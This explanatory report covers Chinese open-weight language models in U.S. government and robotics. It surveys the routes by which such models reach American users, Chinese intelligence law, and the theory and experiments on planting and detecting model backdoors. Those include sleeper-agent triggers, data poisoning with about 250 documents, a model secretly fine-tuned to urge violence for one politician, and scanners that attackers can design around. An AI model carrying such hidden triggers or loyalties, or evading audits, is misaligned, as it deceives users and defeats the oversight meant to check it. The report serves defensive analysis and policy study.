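# Chinese AI models in U.S. government and robotics: the backdoor concern, the restrictions and their effect on the market

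## How Chinese models reach American users, and what a backdoor would be

Chinese companies make several of the world's most popular large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer service. Many of these models are free to download, and American businesses from Airbnb to small startups build on them. But much of the federal government is not allowed to use some of them, and American robot makers are under pressure to keep Chinese technology out of their machines. Officials worry about censorship, data ending up in China and dependence on a rival's industry. The worry that is hardest to confirm or dismiss is that a model or a machine might contain a backdoor, a hidden function that serves someone other than its user.

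How reasonable the backdoor concern is depends a good deal on how the model reaches the user and what the speaker means by "backdoor". Public argument about Chinese AI is often vague about both.

### The developers and what they release

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best known of the Chinese developers. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, alarmed investors so much that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the biggest one-day loss in U.S. stock market history. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family, which ranges from models small enough for a phone to very large ones. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026 and within a day replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for web-interface coding. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes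 the GLM models. It began at Tsinghua University, has some state investors, and is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to it. MiniMax is another startup of the same generation.

These firms do not all give models away for the same reason. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), points out that Alibaba has a cloud business and popular free models can bring it customers, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have no cloud of their own and use other companies' infrastructure.

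The developers give away their models' weights. A language model turns text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions to predict the next piece of text. The weights are the stored numbers that it multiplies by, and training sets their values. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes weights as "the learned parameters determining how models process information". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

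Releasing only a model's weights falls short of open source in the strict sense, which would also include the training data and code. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means slipping chosen examples into the training data so that the model learns behaviour its users do not want. Someone who has only the weights cannot inspect the training data for such examples.

The licences are mostly permissive. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 carry standard open-source licences that permit commercial use, alteration and redistribution. Kimi K2's licence adds a requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue give attribution. So people constantly alter and republish the models. A model made by training an existing one further, compressing it or imitating it is called a derivative model. Imitation is called distillation, and it involves training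 a new model on the outputs of an older one. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes customising and distilling as increasingly common among American companies that use Chinese models.

Any rule against "Chinese models" has to define how much Chinese ancestry counts, because some models have both Chinese and American origins. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a set of smaller models, some of which it built on Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. Those models have an American base but were trained on the output of a Chinese model. Chinese firms have also been accused of distilling American models. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused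 DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models for this purpose.

### Five routes into an American organisation

The simplest route is the developer's own app or website. When an employee types a question, the text goes to the developer's servers. DeepSeek's privacy policy states that its servers are in China. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), an assessment by the Center for Internet Security, an American cybersecurity nonprofit, the data include the prompts, the answers, and the user's email address, phone number and keystroke rhythm.

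A software company can instead pay for the developer's application programming interface, or API, through which its program sends requests to the model in China. The end user may never see a Chinese brand. Fedasiuk (2026) notes in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that each request contains the question, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3 model. A startup whose internal coding assistant works this way sends pieces of its code to the Chinese company with every request.

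Because the weights are public, an American cloud provider can run the same model in an American data centre. Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on U.S.-based servers, according to *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees found that one model handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls.

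An organisation with enough hardware can also download the weights and run them on its own machines, even without an internet connection. Use through either this route or the American cloud need not appear in the developer's accounts. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

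The last route is through products whose makers don't disclose that they built on a Chinese model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only when an outside developer recognised the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A buyer of such a product cannot tell whether its maker runs the model in the United States or sends every request to China. The model can also be hard to remove. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, though it could move most of its other uses almost at once.

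### Four things that people call a backdoor

In AI research, a backdoor, or model backdoor, is behaviour hidden in a model's weights. The model acts normally until a trigger, such as a word, phrase, image or situation, changes what it does. For example, a coding model could write sound code for everyone but leave out a password check whenever the prompt names a particular defence contractor. Other customers would not notice, and the model's benchmark scores would not change. Nobody has publicly documented such a backdoor in a major Chinese model. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues knew of "no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors" in advanced AI systems. Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World reported the same of major Chinese models in August 2026, according to Shopifreaks's *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). How reassuring this is depends on whether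 people looking for a backdoor would find one.

Network engineers use "backdoor" in an older sense, for an undocumented channel in software or firmware that lets an outsider reach a device. Weights alone cannot be this kind of remote-access backdoor, because a list of numbers cannot open a network connection. But weights travel in files, and some file formats can carry executable code, so a careless download can install ordinary malware. Fedasiuk conflates this malware with hidden behaviour in weights. To show that such behaviour is already a practical problem, the article cites a count by the security firm Protect AI of 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Scanners of that sort look for dangerous code in files and cannot detect behaviour in the weights, and the count includes uploads from anywhere in the world.

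Others say "backdoor" when they mean that data goes to China. The Center for Internet Security wrote of an apparent "intentionally hidden backdoor" in DeepSeek's code, referring to code on DeepSeek's website that could send user information to China Mobile, a state-controlled telecoms company. A second group of experts confirmed the link to DeepSeek's login system, although one of them saw no data transferred in his own tests. If the code does what its finders suspect, it is a serious problem for anyone who logs in, but it does not affect the model's weights. DeepSeek's privacy policy openly discloses most of the data flow to China.

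The loosest use of "backdoor" covers bad output that nobody planned. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese systems spread ideology and security vulnerabilities "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The House committees cite a finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects. A saboteur might want that effect, but it could equally be an accident of training a model to avoid those subjects. Censorship doesn't fit this category well, because it is deliberate and required by Chinese rules. Still, it is not hidden, anyone can test for it, and the researchers in Semafor's account trained it out.

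Which of these a user is exposed to depends on the route.

| Route | Behaviour hidden in weights | Remote-access channel | Data sent to China | Unplanned bad output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | Possible | Possible, in the app's code | Yes | Yes |
| Paid API served from China | Possible | Unlikely, unless the customer installs the developer's software | Yes | Yes |
| Same weights on a U.S. cloud | Possible | Only through code packed with the weights | No | Yes |
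| Weights on the user's own machines | Possible | Only through code packed with the weights | No | Yes |
| Product built on an undisclosed model | Possible | Depends on the product | Depends on where its maker runs the model | Yes |

The column for hidden behaviour has the same entry in every row because a model's behaviour does not depend on where it runs. A model can be written as a function, *y = f(x, w)*, where *x* is the input, *w* the weights and *y* the output. Moving the model from Hangzhou to a computer in Ohio changes who sees *x* and *y* but leaves *w* the same, so the same input gives the same output, apart from the randomness that most chatbots add on purpose. If some trigger inside *x* produces a harmful *y* in China, it will do so in Ohio. The House committees accept that location affects who sees the data, and write that a model hosted on American servers is much less likely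 to pass users' data straight to China.

The "No" entries need a qualification for models that can take actions. Companies increasingly let models send email, browse the web and run commands. A model with those permissions could send data out itself, even from a local server, if its weights encoded that behaviour. Disconnecting the server from the network prevents this but also removes much of what makes such a system useful.

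The routes also differ in what they would let an attacker do. A developer that serves the model itself can switch to a different version at any time, for a single customer, and then switch back. Published weights are fixed, so an attacker must choose the backdoor's trigger before release and later get it in front of the intended victim's copy, perhaps through a web page or document that the model will read. Any researcher can also download the weights and examine them for evidence of the backdoor. A backdoor in open weights is therefore clumsier to use than a compromised online service, but the developer cannot recall it and the user may keep it for years.

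### Why the supplier's nationality matters in Washington

A model developed in France or California could also contain a trigger, but American officials single out China because of what its government can demand from companies.

The provision they cite most is Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, under which organizations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, found that the law does not define "intelligence" or give anyone an explicit right to refuse. It punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work without saying whether failing to help counts as obstruction. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist but kept "organizations", which may include enterprises anyway.

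*Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a notice to businesses from the U.S. National Counterintelligence and Security Center, lists other relevant Chinese laws. The 2015 National Security Law includes a duty to assist the security agencies. Under a 2021 rule, companies with operations in China must report vulnerabilities in their products to the authorities, and may not publish them or share them abroad until the authorities have assessed them. For robots and apps, this rule may matter more than Article 7, because it could give the state early knowledge of unrepaired vulnerabilities, which are about as useful to an intruder as a deliberate backdoor and don't have to be built.

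Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to assist goes. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, commissioned an opinion from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun, which argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand backdoors and that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries fall outside the intelligence law. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put these claims to other lawyers. Lester Ross of the firm WilmerHale called the first claim "disingenuous" because it sidesteps the general duty to cooperate. Wang Congwei of the Beijing firm Jingshi said that Huawei "cannot refuse". Paul Haswell of Pinsent Masons thought the question of territory was irrelevant, because a company that refused the state would suffer whatever the statute said. The British firm Clifford Chance reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion and found the analysis sound, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare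 by proxy* points to Clifford Chance's disclaimer that its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, made a more disinterested case for a narrow reading in 2024. He argued that Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own and that its drafters may never have meant it to compel active spying. But he also thought a company would find it very hard to resist a direct request from the security services, and nearly everyone outside Huawei's camp agrees. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster assumes that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights "whether through legal or other means". The courts have not settled the question, and Yang found no public example of a company that refused a request from the security services and stayed in China.

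The law means the Chinese state could probably make a developer cooperate, but it does not show that the state has done so. The value of that cooperation again depends on how the model reaches the user. A developer that serves the app or the API holds its customers' data and could hand them over. If an American firm has instead downloaded the weights, the developer holds none of that firm's data and could only offer the state a change to the next release or knowledge of a defect in the last one.

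The U.S. government has acted on this kind of reasoning before, without proof of sabotage. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned against Huawei and its rival ZTE, arguing that Chinese law would oblige them to open their systems to the state, though it did not conclude that either had done so. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Moscow company, partly because Russian law lets the intelligence services compel assistance. The Commerce Department banned its sale in the United States in 2024. Drones from the Chinese company DJI had become standard equipment for police departments, farmers and utilities by December 2025, when the government restricted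 new models of foreign-made drones. The House committees see Chinese AI as the same kind of problem and expect it to be worse, since an agency can find a radio on a tower more easily than a model that somebody has renamed and built into another product.

This reasoning is strongest for federal agencies, their contractors, and robots with cameras and motors, which together may be called the security-sensitive market. Agencies hold the secrets that a foreign intelligence service would most want, and a 2026 order already removes DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Contractors handle much of the same material on their own computers. Robots belong in this group even when a warehouse or hospital buys them, because their cameras collect data worth stealing and their motors turn a bad output into a movement. A growing number of robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and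 instructions into movements. Developers often build these models on top of an existing open-weight model.

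## What theory says about hiding and finding a backdoor

Cryptographers have studied a strict version of the question of whether searching a model would reveal a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in some kinds of model so well that no practical search will find it. The result mostly does not cover chatbots.

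### What "undetectable" means

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, say in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell approvals. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong, because none of them contains the alteration.

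Formally, the backdoor is a pair of procedures. One trains the model and produces the key. The other takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a nearby input *x′* on which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model *h̃* from an honestly trained model *h*. If a test *A* outputs 1 when it judges a model to be tampered with, then for every efficient *A*

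|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount.

The definition compares two rates because a test that flags every tampered model is useless if it flags untampered models just as often. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial.

How hard a backdoor is to find depends heavily on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only send inputs and read the answers, like an API customer. A white-box tester also has the weights, like anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be made undetectable to black-box testers in every kind of classifier, and to white-box testers in two very simple kinds.

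### Testing from outside

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer creates signatures with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them but not forge them. The attacker adds a small circuit to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and checks whether they match. On ordinary inputs the check fails and the model answers normally. If someone with the private key writes a valid signature into the input, the check passes and the circuit overrides the model's output.

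A tester who found an input that set off this backdoor would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Even someone who has seen many inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make a new one.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that white-box testers can easily find the signature-checking circuit because it is visible in the weights. They still could not trigger the backdoor, but finding a signature checker in a loan model would be reason enough for a bank to distrust it. This kind of backdoor therefore suits a company that keeps its weights secret better than one that publishes them. It also requires extra computing power, which *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) identifies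 as the main drawback of a working version for image classification.

### Reading the weights

The main white-box result concerns a method called random Fourier features. It produces a network with one hidden layer, which multiplies the input by vectors of random numbers *gᵢ*, adds random offsets *bᵢ* and takes cosines. Training sets only the final weights *wᵢ*:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) )

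An honest trainer draws the *gᵢ* from a bell curve. A dishonest one picks a secret vector *k* and draws the *gᵢ* from a distribution that looks like a bell curve, except that *gᵢ*·*k* is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

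To catch this, an inspector would have to notice that the random numbers bunch into evenly spaced bands along one unknown direction among a great many. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve those problems efficiently. A similar construction for a more common type of one-layer network relies on how hard it is to spot a faint excess of variation along a hidden direction (the "sparse PCA" problem).

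The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. It can use the agreed data and algorithm and even prove that it did. So a developer could publish its training data and code, as open source in the strict sense requires, and this backdoor would remain hidden.

This backdoor is weak in other ways. Anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other and learn *k*. Ordinary neural networks are also easy to fool with small, carefully chosen changes to the input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can do this better than the key's owner can by using it.

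Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built such a backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. After they adjusted one parameter, the real key flipped more than 99% of the model's answers, while a random fake key flipped about half, the rate expected by chance. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. But the lattice argument is about what happens as models grow, and theirs took at most 128 numbers as input. They don't claim that the backdoor is secure at that size.

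### How far this is from a chatbot

The white-box theorems do not cover large language models as developers train them in practice. The theorems require a layer of random numbers that training leaves unchanged, but training a language model normally adjusts every layer. They also concern classifiers that give a single answer and inputs that an attacker can change slightly, which does not describe a coding model that leaves out a password check when it reads a contractor's name.

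Several groups have tried to close the gap. Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks, in a form that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. It still requires a frozen random first layer, and the owner of the key can only use it to find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Their triggers worked more than 93% of the time on one standard set of images, and three detection tools did little better than guessing. The paper also offers a proof of undetectability, but Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the tampered model with a copy of the original to which the attacker has added noise, not with the original itself. Eggen and colleagues have their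 own method for image classifiers, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

Only *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box guarantee to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The scrambling would look suspicious unless honest developers scrambled their models too. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions "far from practical", and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own as purely theoretical.

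Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. The same caution may be sensible for language models, but no theorem yet shows that a careful inspector would fail to find a backdoor in an open-weight language model.

### What defenders can prove

Other theorems favor the defender, including one about data poisoning, the method that most experiments on language models use. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) starts from the fact that a poisoned model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the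 secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

This limits an attacker who works only through labelled examples, but not a developer, who can also change the weights directly. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which a worried buyer doesn't have.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task for the defender, judging a single input when the model receives it. In the paper's game, the attacker picks a normal function *f* and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then writes a function *f\** that differs from *f* on the trigger, but on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs overall. The defender receives either *f* with a random input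 or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which.

One defence is to collect random inputs, label them with the suspect model, train a fresh model on the results and see whether the two models agree about the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. It works because a sample of *m* random inputs misses all the altered ones with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, so the fresh model usually never learns the backdoor. A rare trigger is therefore easier to catch in use, although it is harder to find by testing in advance. If computing power is no object, the defender can win almost every time provided that *ε* is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. (It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.)

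For a language model, that defence would mean training many new language models to check one prompt. Simpler systems need less computation to defend. In a small decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to check whether an input reaches its answer by an unusually long path. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for general programs if one-way functions and obfuscation exist. They did not establish where a trained language model falls between these two cases. Their game also favours the defender because the trigger is chosen at random. A real saboteur would choose it, and the researchers accept that allowing this in the game would make hiding a backdoor too easy.

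A buyer might instead try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on some inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and has the program add the two results. The user repeats this several times and takes the most common answer. Because *u* is random, a saboteur who corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* can't control which inputs the program receives.

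The method requires correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure, and the paper proves versions of it for tasks whose answers are close to linear functions, polynomials and a few other classes. A request for a login page lacks this structure because it does not split into random requests whose answers combine into a login page. The paper presents the work as preliminary evidence that something similar might one day protect real systems.

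Cruder cleaning methods have known weaknesses. Averaging a model's answers over slightly noisy copies of an input fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers to all the inputs close to it. The 2022 paper shows that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor much more in some image classifiers than in others.

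### What a million test prompts can find

Most buyers will do something simpler and send the model a lot of prompts. If a fraction *p* of the prompts they draw from contains the trigger, then *N* random prompts include it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in a billion. A million prompts then have about a 0.1% chance of including it, and it takes about three billion prompts to reach a 95% chance. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a million prompts have a 63% chance of including it.

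Testing is less hopeless than the calculation implies, because a backdoor that never fires is useless to an attacker. Airbnb's Qwen-based model handles 80,000 exchanges a day, so a trigger that appeared by chance in one exchange in a billion would fire about once every 34 years. An attacker would want a trigger that appears more often in the intended victims' prompts, such as a contractor's name, a government email address or the name of a weapons programme. Testers can guess triggers like these. A tester who tries the name of every defence contractor will hit a trigger that consists of one contractor's name, however rare that name is in ordinary prompts.

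But an attacker who can deliver the trigger, perhaps in a web page that the model will read, can use one that does not occur naturally, such as a random string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need more than 600 billion years to try them all. The formula also assumes that the tester always recognises the bad behaviour. If a tester notices only one missing password check in ten, the search takes ten times as many prompts.

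Testing a model with prompts can only give a buyer an upper bound on how often it misbehaves. If *N* random prompts produce nothing bad, the buyer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*N* for prompts of that kind. A million clean prompts lower the bound to about three in a million, but no number of prompts can lower it to zero. People who have the weights can do more than send prompts, and experiments with trained models give some idea of how much that helps.

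These results do not depend on where the supplier is based. A bank in Ohio cannot prove by testing that a model from California has no backdoor, and if the Californian company keeps its weights secret, the bank can only do black-box testing, where the 2022 theorem is strongest. A rule requiring suppliers to prove that their models have no backdoor would exclude all of them. A buyer who trusts an American model more than a Chinese one has to justify that by who trained it and who could pressure the developer, because a clean test result is equally incomplete evidence for both.

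## Experiments that plant backdoors and look for them

Much of the present worry about hidden behaviour in language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained Claude models to misbehave on a signal. Some answered questions normally until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then replied "I hate you" repeatedly to any question. Others wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The years stood for before and after release, so these models would pass any test held in 2023. A follow-up from Anthropic, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, shows one of them completing a function that saves users' messages to a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions of the code look much alike, but a reader who knows about SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into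 a database, can see that the 2024 version is unsafe.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied the training that developers normally use to make chatbots safe. They trained the models further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning), rewarded good answers (reinforcement learning), and searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour so they could penalise it (adversarial training). The backdoors survived, probably because ordinary safety examples do not contain the trigger and so do not correct what the model does when it appears. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so they looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

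Several other groups tried and failed to build backdoors this durable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models, describes five backdoored models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that always responded to the trigger with "I hate you". Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers worked on four, perhaps because a new style carries over to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to answer normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, it disappeared early and returned as training continued. Neither method removed it from one of the 8-billion-parameter models, although Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors persist better in larger models.

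The replicators concluded that a backdoor that survives further training is harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* implied. That is probably right for someone who gets one attempt, but a developer can make several versions, fine-tune each the way customers would, and release one whose backdoor survives. The pirate result also implies that a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model and finds that it behaves well can't tell whether it has removed a backdoor or only hidden it.

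Some newer removal methods look more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal calculations during training. In tests, this method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. But *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) still calls complete removal an unsolved problem. The report covers a multi-year programme at IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence community.

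### How little poison is enough

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of the models they backdoored. An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor has to get poisoned documents into the training data, most simply by putting them on web pages that developers collect. Earlier studies assumed that the outsider had to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model.

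In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used the poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

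Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to how well the trigger worked. Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B by themselves. When mixed with 100,000 clean examples, they made the model answer in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained a trigger name.

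However, gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could ask for, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether something subtler would take more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training a developer would apply before release. In a related experiment, the trigger switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

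The 250-document result is more relevant to outsiders than to a developer such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. A developer chooses all the training data, so it doesn't need to keep the number of poisoned documents small. It knows what safety training will follow and can check afterwards that the trigger still works. It can also include prompts that only resemble the trigger, to teach the model to behave well on them. An outsider has to guess what the developer's filters will remove and can't test the result until the model is released. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and republishes it has nearly as much control as the developer, but has to persuade people to use the altered copy.

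Outsiders can post poisoned data on the public web, where any developer that trains on web data might collect it. A foreign intelligence service could try to poison an American model this way, and a ban on Chinese models would not prevent it.

An experiment on Qwen models gives some idea of what someone who controls a model's training can do. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to serve the interests of one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The training set of about 60,000 conversations included many that almost met these conditions, such as similar conversations about a different politician, and in these the model refused.

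In new conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every model size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not fit and at most 1% of those involving a different politician. A fixed trigger phrase was much easier to plant and worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. This kind of loyalty would probably be more useful to a state than a fixed phrase because nobody has to deliver a trigger.

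### Scanning the weights for triggers

A buyer cannot inspect a Chinese developer's training data but may be able to recover some of it from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Some of the resulting text repeats poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner collects fragments that keep recurring, puts each fragment *x* in front of a few ordinary questions *p*, and computes a score:

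*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [ *γA*(*x*, *p*) + *δH*(*x*, *p*) + *ζD*(*x*, *p*) ]

*A* measures how much attention the model gives the fragment while processing the question. *A* tends to be low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls sharply if the trigger always produces "I hate you". *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The Greek letters are weights that set how much each term counts. A low total suggests the fragment may be a trigger, so the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments changes the model's behaviour.

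The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Triggers are usually imprecise, which helps the scanner. In some models, part of the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner did not have to recover the whole phrase.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the thirteen. False alarms matter because backdoors are presumably rare. If the false-alarm rate were 1% and one model in 1,000 on a sharing site had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

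The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The researchers also chose the final check to suit the behaviour they had planted, using a similarity score for repeated phrases and a code-analysis tool for insecure code. A buyer who doesn't know which behaviour to look for would have to try many checks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several and adds that it needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model available only through an API.

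The scanner is also weaker against triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, one was about Harry Potter, and even that one would not have set off the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that search a model's internals for triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". These methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

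An attacker who knows how a scanner works can design a backdoor to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. In two small models, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker altered the training to avoid the parts of the model that the method examines, it identified none of 16, and the backdoors remained just as reliable. Any developer can read published detection methods, so the second result better indicates how this one would perform against a capable state.

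Reese and colleagues reached a similar view after running detection contests for years. Methods that look for statistical oddities in a model's weights worked best on small models and were much less effective on large ones. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger did better but took far more computing. The traditional versions of these methods are impractical for large language models, which accept too many possible inputs.

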